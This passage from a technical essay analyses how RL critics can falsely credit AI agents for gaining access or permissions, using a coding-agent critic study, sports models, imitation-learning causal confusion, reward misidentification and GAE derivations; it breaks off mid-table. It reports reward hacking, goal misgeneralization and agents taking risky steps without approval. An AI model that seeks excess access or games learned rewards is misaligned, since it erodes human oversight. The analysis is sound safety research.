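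The standard value model receives no description of the policy, so it can follow changes in the policy's competence only by updating its own weights. Its poor results when comparing checkpoints suggest that it does this badly. However, *V0* differs from the standard model in architecture, input and loss, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters most.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the ranking loss. With cross-entropy alone, *V0* scored 0.686 at ranking tasks within one policy's record. Adding the ranking loss raised this modestly, to 0.705, while training with the ranking loss alone gave 0.578. A model that relied entirely on the shortcut would have scored 0.5, so cross-entropy training alone had not reduced *V0* to judging policies by their strength. Although the shortcut is possible in theory, it did little harm in this experiment.

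### A critic trained on real coding work

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on records from OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. They divided 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished. The critic scores completed segments, whereas a value model in reinforcement learning must also score unfinished work. The case is still useful here because the critic's training labels come from what users later did with the agent's code.

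Those labels are scarce. Only 4% of segments have a score for code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change, and 6% have a record of whether the pull request was merged. To make use of the rest, Wang and colleagues had a language model check every segment for 24 features, such as whether the agent misunderstood the request, skipped testing or annoyed the user. They trained one version of their 4-billion-parameter critic to predict only success, and another to predict both success and these features, which they call rubrics.

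Real outcomes were hard to predict. The critic with rubrics had an AUC of 0.69 for code survival, meaning it had a 69% chance of scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The success-only critic reached 0.65. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The rubric data also show that associations in deployment records can be misleading. In the benchmarks, attempts where the agent repeated the same failed action at least three times succeeded 19–20 percentage points less often than other attempts, but in the OpenHands records, such segments succeeded 6 points more often. Repeating a failed action can hardly have helped, so something else about those segments or their labels must explain the difference. OpenHands segments where the agent took risky steps without explicit approval also succeeded 5 points more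 often, while the benchmarks showed no clear association. This is possibly because these steps include pushing code directly to the main branch, which could make the code more likely to survive regardless of its quality. A critic trained on these outcomes could learn to reward both behaviors.

Wang and colleagues then used their critics to choose among several attempts at the same task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made four attempts per task. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with choosing at random. It includes only tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

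| Critic | Four Sonnet 4.5 attempts | Four Opus 4.5 attempts | All eight attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benchmark data only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Success only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Success and rubrics | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

The success-only critic improved results with Sonnet but worsened them with Opus. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on sparse outcomes alone encourages a critic to rely on cues specific to one model, and that rubrics make it more robust. The samples are small, however. The eight-attempt comparison covers 148 tasks and the single-model comparisons can't cover more, so Opus's 8.1-point loss represents at most about 12 tasks.

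This result does not show that the critic confused competence with success. In the Opus test, all four attempts came from the same model, so a bonus or penalty for how competent Opus seemed would have applied to all of them and left their ranking unchanged. The harmful cue must have varied among Opus's own attempts. The critic trained only on benchmark data, without deployment records, shows the same pattern of a gain for Sonnet and a loss for Opus, so this kind of failure doesn't require users' trust in particular models. The tests also did not vary the agents' access.

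Competence may matter more when the critic compares all eight attempts. The critic with rubrics gained 15.9 points in that comparison, far more than with either model alone. Part of this gain may come from recognizing which model is better at a given task, which a critic can do only when attempts by both models compete. But the larger set also gives the critic more attempts to choose from and includes different tasks, so the cause of the larger gain remains unclear.

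Wang and colleagues used the critic's scores to select 3,673 segments for fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter coding model, which raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 46.6% to 47.8%. The rate was 46.2% when the model was fine-tuned on randomly chosen segments instead, and 50.4% when it was fine-tuned on segments whose code had fully survived. Any misleading cue that raises a segment's score also makes the segment more likely to enter the training data.

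### The nearest direct measurements come from sport

No published experiment appears to test directly whether a critic overrates an AI agent's influence. The closest measurements come from sports analytics, where researchers fit value functions to records of teams and players whose skill varies widely.

In American football, an expected-points model predicts how many points will follow from a given situation, such as third down with eight yards to go. Analysts who want values for an average team have usually left team quality out of the input. In *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics*, Brill, Yee and colleagues (2024) explain that such a model overestimates how many points an average team will score, because good teams score more and run more of the plays in the records. They counted a team as good if bookmakers favored it by more than three points and as bad if it was the underdog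 by more than three. Good teams ran 32% of all plays and bad teams 26%, and good teams scored 0.7 more points per drive (an unbroken spell with the ball). Brill and colleagues correct the overestimate by adding the bookmakers' point spread to the input and setting it to zero to predict points for evenly matched teams.

Soccer offers a closer parallel to influence. In *Introducing On Ball Value (OBV)*, the sports-data company Hudl argues that other value models overvalue passes made during long possessions, because stronger teams have longer possessions. Like broad access, a long possession is part of the situation and also a sign of who is in it. Hudl therefore left the possession's history out of its own model's input. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison. Keeping the ball may also have real benefits, such as pulling defenders out of position, in which case leaving out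 the history would discard a true effect along with the false one.

Davis and Robberechts (2024), in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability*, measured how much skilled players distort a model that predicts whether a shot will score. Good finishers take more shots, so the model learns from a sample tilted toward them. A model trained without Lionel Messi's shots put him 127.6 goals above expectation. When they added 4,000 simulated shots by a player 25% better than average to the training data, Messi's surplus fell to 120.8.

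The distortion was larger with real data. Messi scored 375 goals from 1,862 shots in open play, and the standard model predicted about 247. Davis and Robberechts adjusted the model so that its predictions matched outcomes separately for defenders, midfielders and attackers who shoot rarely, sometimes or often. When they weighted these groups by their number of players, the prediction fell to about 225 goals. By this estimate, the standard model overstated what an average player would have scored from Messi's shots by about 10%. Shooting frequency and position are only rough signs of skill, so the true figure could differ.

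Davis and Robberechts say that more flexible models would probably pick up more of this bias because they fit the observed data more closely. They also point out that two uses of such a model conflict, because the most accurate forecast for the shots players actually took is not the best estimate of what a typical player would do with them.

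## Causal confusion in imitation and reward learning, and how far it carries over

With simulated robots and video games, researchers can put a misleading clue into a model's input, change the conditions and see what the model does. Sports records can't show directly what happens when skill and situation vary separately, because nobody can replay a soccer season with the players' skill held fixed. Much of the work in simulation concerns models that copy an expert. Other experiments use models that learn what people prefer, or what earns reward.

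### The brake light

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the policy learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example of how this can go wrong. A network learns to drive from images that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who stops for a pedestrian holds the brake down for many frames, and the light is already on in almost all of them. The network can therefore predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian, with little error on the recorded drives. This fails on the road because the network brakes only if the light is already on, which requires the car to be braking. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered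 has to use the pedestrian, and it drives well.

The light and the braking have a common cause in the previous moment. The driver's earlier press on the pedal switched on the light, and the reason for it, such as a pedestrian in the road, usually still calls for braking now. If X_t is the input at time t and A_t is the expert's action, behavioral cloning estimates

P(A_t | X_t)

but the car needs

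P(A_t | do(X_t))

which describes how the expert would act if someone set the input directly, for instance by switching the light on by hand. This is the same gap between seeing and setting that affects a critic, with the expert's action in place of the return.

To test whether networks make this mistake, de Haan and colleagues gave them the expert's previous action as an extra input. They used five tasks: MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a small symbol on the screen showed the previous action. Comparison networks had the same architecture and demonstrations, but saw random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper, and the ordinary screen without the symbol in the games.

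All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When the networks had to act, the comparison networks approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison networks did but scored lower.

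De Haan and colleagues also reproduce figures from an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the OpenHands critic). Two networks with the same architecture learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, but only one received the car's past positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
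| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the expert better but drove worse. Collisions varied widely (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), so they would be weak evidence alone, but the other two driving measures were also worse with history. De Haan and colleagues, not the earlier study, attribute the result to causal confusion. Their interpretation fits the figures, but the comparison does not rule out other causes.

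### Copying the last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied the most common form of this mistake, which they call the copycat problem. If a recording of a car at a red light lasts 100 steps and the light turns green once, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only at the step where the driver pulls away. It is right about 99% of the time, but on the road it would never drive off.

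Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's actions change slowly and a policy's input reveals the previous action. They trained policies on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was almost 40 times smaller for the cloned policy than for the expert. The policies that most copied their previous actions also tended to earn the least reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started running.

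Not all newer policies have this fault. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar measurement on two kinds of policy. Older regression policies, which predict an action directly, depended on their previous actions even more than the expert did. Diffusion policies, which gradually turn random noise into a sequence of actions, depended on their previous actions much less than the expert did.

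In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies and found that long histories often did little harm, given enough data and a suitable architecture. They suggest that a poor architecture could explain some earlier failures. They also say that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

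The problem can still be severe. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, November 2026) describes a policy that learned to fly a simulated drone from about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. Its median error on expert flights outside the training data was 0.02 meters per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. Replacing the last command in its input with one from another frame changed its output by a median of 0.85 meters per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead.

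Removing an input can work in other cases. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) left a large robot model unchanged and trained a small add-on to correct it. The add-on learned from moments when a human operator took over, using the operator's action minus the large model's action as its target. They prove that if the add-on also receives the large model's action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, regardless of the amount of data. They therefore withheld that input, and two hours of human corrections raised success on a real socket-insertion task from 10.0% to 53.3%.

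Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", because each known case has needed its own remedy or expensive questioning of the expert. In *GABRIL*, which supports this view, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human players looked and trained networks to focus on the same parts of the screen. This helped in Atari games, including versions that displayed the previous action, and in simulated driving. A player's gaze can pick out a pedestrian or a ball, but it has no obvious counterpart for an agent's competence, which is not an object in the input.

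*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a different shortcut in the robot model GR00T-N1.6. The model followed 100% of instructions that named a position but only 5% of those that named an object's color, because the word "red" triggered a downward movement wherever the red object was.

### Rewards learned from preferences

A reward model, unlike a critic, scores behavior that has already happened. Developers often train reward models by showing people two attempts at a task and asking which is better. If r(A) and r(B) are the model's total scores for attempts A and B, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers B is

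P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

where σ again converts a score into a probability. The ranking loss in *V0* has the same form, but here a bonus for competence does not cancel if A and B come from different policies. In the worked example, 60% of all successes had broad access, compared with 35% of all failures. A reward model that saw access but not competence, and learned from random pairs of one success and one failure, would therefore score broad access higher even though access contributed nothing.

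*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examined what such models learn in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target; in Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, which the researchers used to generate 52,326 preferences between attempts. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

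| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Behavior that the learned reward favored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | Folding the arm and spinning fast |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | Moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | Turning the end of the arm in circles near the itch |

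The reward models were accurate on new comparisons of the same kind, yet they gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones. In Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failures therefore came from the learned rewards, and policy training had worked as intended.

The spinning arm shows how a weak correlation can become the main goal. In the training data, the arm moved slightly faster in high-reward states, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy could then raise its score by spinning far faster than any arm in the data. As in a pooled deployment log, the attempts in the data differed widely in competence, because Tien and colleagues produced them with a single expert policy but replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones. Any feature that was more common in the better attempts would have predicted people's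 preferences. The paper does not measure how much of the link between speed and reward came from these differences in competence.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds, greatly improved Reacher. It did not help in Feeding.
- Errors in the stated preferences made the policies much worse, while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high.
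- Hiding the food from the reward model in a separate Feeding experiment cut success from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy that could not see the food but learned from the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time.
- Larger networks did not reliably help. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the states that the new policy visited.
- In Itch Scratching, more data and larger networks both failed. Success improved sharply only when the input stated outright whether the robot had scratched the itch.

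The case where the food was hidden from the reward model is the closest match to a critic that lacks information about competence. Because the reward model could not observe the food, it put too much weight on the spoon's distance from the mouth, and the robot spilled the food before moving the spoon into place. A critic that cannot observe competence may likewise put too much weight on access.

Recent papers still address this problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives response length and style as features that language-model reward models can mistake for quality. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) argues that knowing which of two attempts a person preferred is not enough to identify why they preferred it. Its method adds people's stated reasons, such as "avoids collisions", which made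 reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when conditions changed. Reasons like these describe visible behavior, so they would help separate competence from acquired influence only if people could tell whether access had contributed to a result.

### The coin and the critic

A policy can pursue the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) with CoinRun, a game where the player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them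 to pursue the wrong goal.

The agent may still collect the coin by accident. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), found that its agent collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Someone who saw only the success rate could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent was looking for the coin.

Most studies of this kind examine only behavior, but Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic. They compared its predictions for 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to assign high values to the end of a level, where rewards had arrived during training. This was not an error in the training levels, because reaching the end there meant reaching the coin.

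The critic had learned to associate reward with being at the wall at the end of the level, while the policy had learned to associate it with moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic's predictions peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept running and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it. So a policy does not necessarily try to stay in a state that its critic overrates, and an evaluator who wants to know about both has to test both.

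More varied training largely prevented the mistake. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the upper right corner until the cheese was placed over a fairly large area around that corner during training.

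### Comparison with a critic that overrates influence

In all these cases, a model relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in its training data, but the correlation breaks down once a policy acts or the conditions change. The cases differ in ways that matter for influence.

| | What the model predicts | Common cause of the cue and the answer | Change that exposes the error | Whether the learner sees the consequences |
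|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator and the brake light | The expert's action | The previous situation and action | The imitator drives, so its own actions control the light | No, if it trains only on fixed demonstrations |
| Reward model and the spinning arm | Which attempt a person prefers | Possibly the competence behind each attempt | A policy pursues the learned reward beyond the training data | Only if people compare the new attempts |
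| Critic and the end of the level | Future reward | The level design, which puts the coin by the wall | The coin moves | Only if some training levels have the coin elsewhere |
| Critic and broad access | Future reward | The policy's competence | A policy gains access without becoming more competent | Yes, if the later results enter its training data |

The first difference is how much information the model has. The pedestrian is visible in the driving images, so a network could learn the right rule from them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) accordingly classifies de Haan and colleagues' problem as spurious correlation without an explicit hidden confounder. The brake-light example is therefore a close parallel only if the critic's input reveals competence through something other than access.

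Another difference is where the errors occur. Guo and colleagues note that one earlier paper rejects the causal explanation of imitation failures and attributes them to covariate shift, in which a policy's own mistakes take it into situations unlike those in its training data. Covariate shift could account for much of the drone's failure, but it can't account for the critic's error in the worked example, which already appears on recorded tasks where the weak policy had broad access. The critic can therefore overrate influence even in familiar states, though a policy that seeks unusual amounts of access could add errors from unfamiliar ones.

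Feedback is the main reason to expect a critic to do better than an imitator. An imitator trained on fixed recordings gets no feedback when its car fails to brake. In a live loop, a weak policy that gains broad access still succeeds 40% of the time, and those results can enter the critic's next round of training. But the CoinRun critic also learned in a live loop, over 200 million steps, and its error went uncorrected because no training level separated the coin from the wall. Live feedback helps only when the records include cases where influence and competence diverge. Even then it may fail, as in Tien and colleagues' experiments, where adding comparisons of the latest policy's attempts did not remove the error.

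Finally, an imitator's prediction is also its action, so a mistake affects behavior immediately, whereas a critic's mistake can affect behavior only through the policy update.

### Access can really help

The brake light is a poor model of influence in one important respect. It has no effect on whether the driver should brake, so a network can ignore it without any loss, whereas access often does help an agent succeed.

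Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment comes closer. An agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using each one to open a chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. The number of chests that the agent can open is

min(number of keys, number of chests)

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key let the agent open one more chest. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. It sometimes even tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory, which it already had.

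Like a key, a permission is useful when a task requires it and may be worthless otherwise. An agent that learned from tasks where permissions were scarce could keep seeking them after it had enough. This can happen with a single policy and no confounding by competence, so overvalued influence can have causes other than the one examined here. Langosco and colleagues describe only the agent's behavior in the experiment with keys, and they analyze the critic only in CoinRun.

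The Feeding task shows that removing misleading inputs may not be enough, because a reward model can also learn the wrong relationship from a relevant input. The spoon's position relative to the mouth matters, but in most of the training data the spoon approached from in front, and the model learned that moving further in that direction was always better, even past the mouth. A critic could similarly learn correctly that some access helps but wrongly generalize that more is always better.

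Wen and colleagues faced a related difficulty with copycat policies. They warn that removing all information about the previous action may be counterproductive, because a policy often needs some of it to choose the next action. Their method removes only the information that the previous action does not share with the next. This criterion would not isolate the benefit of access, because access shares information with later reward through competence as well as through any real effect. The shared information alone does not show which is responsible.

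Hiding an agent's access from the critic might also fail, as hiding the last command did for Lee's drone. A transcript that omits the agent's permissions may still show which tools it used or how long it worked without a human check.

Even if a developer could remove every trace of access, doing so would improve the critic only for some sets of records. If broad access really adds 5 percentage points, a critic that ignores it is off by 5 points. In the worked example, confounding adds 24 points to the observed gap, so ignoring access is much better than accepting that gap. Between successive checkpoints of similar competence, confounding might add only about 1 point, and ignoring access would be the larger mistake.

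## When the mistaken estimate changes the policy

Suppose a critic has learned the 24-point gap from the worked example and predicts 0.24 too much reward whenever an agent has broad access. This error cancels out completely in some policy updates but outweighs the real results of the agent's work in others.

### Why a wrong baseline is harmless on average

PPO and related methods use policy gradients. For each recorded action, they multiply the estimated advantage by ∇log π(a|s), the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to change to make that action more likely. When the advantage is the observed return minus the critic's prediction, G − V(s), the prediction is only a baseline, a level that results have to beat. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that such a baseline leaves the average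 update unchanged, however inaccurate it is. Averaged over the policy's actions, its contribution is

E[V(s)·∇log π(a|s)] = V(s)·∇Σ_a π(a|s) = V(s)·∇1 = 0

because V(s) is the same for every action in that state and the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1.

Suppose an agent with broad access is equally likely to take two actions, which lead to success 70% and 50% of the time. The true value of the state is 0.60, so the advantages should average +0.10 and −0.10. If the critic predicts 0.84 instead, they become −0.14 and −0.34. Both are negative, but the update can't make both actions less likely, since the agent has to take one of them. Only the difference of 0.20 matters, and the error doesn't change it, so the better action still becomes more likely.

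Shan and colleagues have this property in mind when they argue that value models resist reward hacking and tolerate imperfect critics. Their argument is sound when the policy update uses the full observed return, but it does not extend to bootstrapping.

Even with observed returns, deployment records can break the conditions of the proof, which requires a baseline that depends only on what happened before the action. Suppose a log stores only each session's final permission level, and the developer gives that level to the critic. The baseline will then be higher in sessions where the agent asked for access and got it, and the update will wrongly discourage asking. Wei and colleagues give a sufficient condition for critics with extra information, which is that the information must be independent of the current action given the state.

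The actions must also come from the policy being updated. In the worked example, suppose each agent chooses whether to request access. A critic given neither the policy nor the choice as input predicts 0.60 for everyone. Since the strong policy makes 80% of the requests, requests have an average advantage of +0.12 and decisions not to request have −0.12, even though access has no effect. PPO's usual correction weights each action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. In principle this removes the difference, provided the developer knows which policy produced each record.

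### How bootstrapping rewards access

Observed returns are unbiased but noisy. Suppose that asking for administrator rights before starting work lowers an agent's true chance of success from 62% to 60%, perhaps because the request takes time. The developer would need about 4,800 attempts with the request and as many without it before a difference of 2 percentage points reached twice its standard error.

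Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues analyze, reduces this noise by relying partly on the critic's predictions for later states. It starts from the change in prediction at each step, plus any reward received:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and adds up these changes, giving later ones less weight:

Â_t = δ_t + γλ·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

In their simulated robot tasks, values of λ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. A value below 1 introduces bias only if the critic is wrong.

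To find the bias from overrated access, write the critic's prediction as the true value plus a false bonus, V(s) = V^π(s) + b·I(s), where I is 1 if the agent has broad access and 0 if it doesn't. The true value contributes no bias, so the error in the advantage comes only from the bonus:

error = Σ_l (γλ)^l · [γ·b·I_{t+l+1} − b·I_{t+l}]

= −b·I_t + bγ(1−λ) · Σ_l (γλ)^l · I_{t+l+1}

Here l counts steps from 0. The second line follows from the first because each later state appears twice, with a plus sign as the state that one action leads to and with a minus sign as the state where the next action begins. At λ = 1 the two terms cancel. When λ is below 1, the minus term has less weight, so part of the bonus is left over.

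The term −b·I_t depends only on the state before the action, so it is an ordinary baseline error and averages out. The remaining sum rewards the agent for having access in later states, which the action can affect.

Take b = 0.24 and γ = 1. If an action gains access that lasts for the remaining n steps of the task, the update over-credits that action by

b(1−λ) · (1 + λ + … + λ^{n−1}) = b(1 − λ^n)

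At λ = 0.95 this comes to about 0.10 with 10 steps left and 0.24 with 100. The formula gives the excess credit that the action keeps. When the agent gains access, the critic's prediction rises by b too much, and the action gets credit for the rise. At the end of the task, the real result falls short of the inflated prediction by b. With λ = 1 the update subtracts the whole shortfall from that action's credit, but with a lower λ it subtracts only λ^n of it.

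The table applies this to the agent whose request for access lowers its success rate from 62% to 60%. It shows the update's estimate of the average advantage, in percentage points, of asking for access over continuing with the work.

| Steps left after the request | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 2 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| 10 | +7.6 | +0.3 | −2.0 |
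| 100 | +21.9 | +13.2 | −2.0 |

At λ = 0.95, the update has the right sign when one step remains and the wrong sign when two or more remain. In language-model training a step is often a single token, so a request near the start of a task may have thousands of steps after it. Actions that prepare for the request also receive false credit. An action ten steps before the one that secures access receives about 60% as much.

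The critic in the worked example also underestimates the strong policy's success rate. The policy succeeds 80% of the time, but the critic predicts 72% with broad access and 48% without. This general underestimate affects both choices equally if they leave the same number of steps, and only the 24-point difference between the predictions favors requesting broad access.

The estimate has the wrong sign whenever b(1 − λ^n) exceeds the true cost of seeking access, so the size of b matters as much as λ. For two successive checkpoints that differ by 2 percentage points, the confounded gap was 1.2 points, which is too small to reverse a 2-point cost for any λ. If access really raised success by 5 points, encouraging the agent to seek it would be right, but the update could overestimate the gain at 29 points and train the agent to give up too much for it.

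### Adjusting λ to the length of the task

With a fixed λ, long tasks depend almost entirely on the critic. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VAPO* that at λ = 0.95 the final reward has a weight of only about 0.006 for a token 100 steps earlier. They therefore raise λ with the length L of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The reward then keeps a weight of roughly e^(−1/α) at the first token of a long response, regardless of its length. By the same formula as before, an agent that gains access at the start and keeps it gets false credit of about b(1 − e^(−1/α)) for that access.

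| Setting | Weight of the outcome at the first token | False credit when b = 0.24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| *VAPO*, α = 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 0.24 |
| *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, α = 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Wei and colleagues, α = 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

The adjustment in *VAPO* spreads the reward over a fixed share of the response instead of a fixed number of tokens, but early tokens still get their credit from the critic. Even with the least bootstrapping in the table, the false credit is six times the 2 points actually lost by making the request. For a loss of that size to keep the right sign, α would have to be above about 11.5.

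### Updating the policy before the outcome arrives

Setting λ to 1 removes the bias only if the record runs to the end of the task. A deployed agent may work for days, and the result that counts may come weeks later, when someone merges its code or throws it away. A developer who doesn't want to wait can cut the record after n steps and let the critic's prediction stand in for the rest:

Â_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^{n−1}·r_{t+n−1} + γ^n·V(s_{t+n}) − V(s_t)

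If the agent has broad access at the cut, the last prediction includes the false bonus, which adds an error of γ^n·b·I(s_{t+n}) to the advantage on top of the harmless baseline error. At γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, this extra error is the full 24 points however many steps the record covers. Lowering λ does not reduce the false credit if the agent keeps its access until the cut. The credit is still b, because the shortfall that would have offset part of it comes after the record ends.

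*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a training method that updates the policy in this way. Answers to math problems could run to 24,000 tokens, but the method paused generation every 8,000 tokens, updated the policy, then continued the unfinished answers. Where an answer was cut off, it assumed that the next state had the same value as the last one. The method made training up to 2.5 times as efficient, and the resulting model scored 62% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), slightly above *VAPO*'s 60%.

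The critic learned only from finished answers, so its targets contained real outcomes. But the policy update used each token once, in the window that produced it, and did not revisit it after the outcome was known. If a confounded critic credited an agent for gaining access in an early window, later evidence could change the credit for similar actions in future tasks, but not the update the agent had already received.

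An unfinished answer can also be counted as a failure, which avoids using the critic's estimate at the end of the record but penalizes slow work. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that a truncated answer typically gets a reward of 0, even if it would have been correct. At the start of one of its runs, about 40% of responses hit the 8,000-token limit. Whether the penalty would also discourage access depends on whether access makes tasks longer.

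Truncating a trajectory can improve credit assignment. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) examined failed attempts in which a PPO-trained agent stopped learning anything useful partway through. Under GAE, the uninformative later steps lowered the average advantage of the first 500 tokens, and more of these steps lowered it further. Removing them raised it again. A bonus for access would raise the credit for earlier actions instead of lowering it, but both errors affect that credit through the critic's estimates of later states.

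### Rewarding a gain in value, or its level

GAE is closely related to reward shaping, in which a developer adds extra rewards to speed up learning. A safe form, potential-based shaping, assigns each state a score Φ and pays the agent for changes in the score:

r′ = r + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent receives a bonus when it gains access and gives it back when it loses the access or the task ends, provided that the final state has a score Φ of zero. Over a whole task, these adjustments to the reward add up to −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the best policy unchanged, even if Φ is a poor guide to success.

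Schulman and colleagues show that GAE is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the critic as the potential Φ, followed by an extra discount λ. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent enters it and subtracts it on the next step. At λ = 1 these two terms cancel. A lower λ shrinks the subtraction more because it comes later, so part of the added potential remains. The guarantee for potential-based shaping depends on the terms canceling, so it doesn't justify bootstrapping from a confounded critic.

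Rewarding the agent for the level of the critic's prediction is much more dangerous, because the agent never has to give any of that reward back. With b = 0.24, an agent with broad access would collect a false bonus of 0.24 at every step, or 24 over 100 steps, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* how badly such a reward can fail even when the value function is correct. In their three-state example, a common state has a reward of 0, an instrumental state has a reward of −1, and a goal state has a large reward M. An agent that tries to move from the common state reaches the instrumental state with a small probability ε at each step. From there it can move to the goal or stay. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state and has to wait again.

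The best policy always moves. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, it earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the training reward is M/20, or 5, in the instrumental state because that state leads to the goal. An agent that stays there earns 5 per step by the training reward, while one that keeps moving earns about 1.03. The policy that maximizes the training reward therefore stays in the instrumental state forever, where its true reward averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

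Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of mixing between reward and value, however slight, if M is large enough and ε small enough. They identify two features of an environment that make it vulnerable:

- states with high reward that the agent can't visit often
- states with high value that it can visit often, but that pay well below average

Access could fit this description, because an agent can finish a task only once but can hold a permission until someone revokes it. However, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and a time limit on each task would restrict how long an agent could benefit from waiting.

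Marklund and colleagues describe similar behavior in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent learned from a reward model that gave credit for states that usually came before a reward, and it climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. They also recount an older experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it. A developer who rewarded each new permission without penalizing lost ones could similarly teach an agent to drop permissions and ask for them again.

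### Other uses of a critic

Developers also use critics to choose between actions, select finished attempts and filter training data. The table shows how a false bonus for access affects each use, with the sizes from the worked example.

| Use | Effect of the false bonus | Size |
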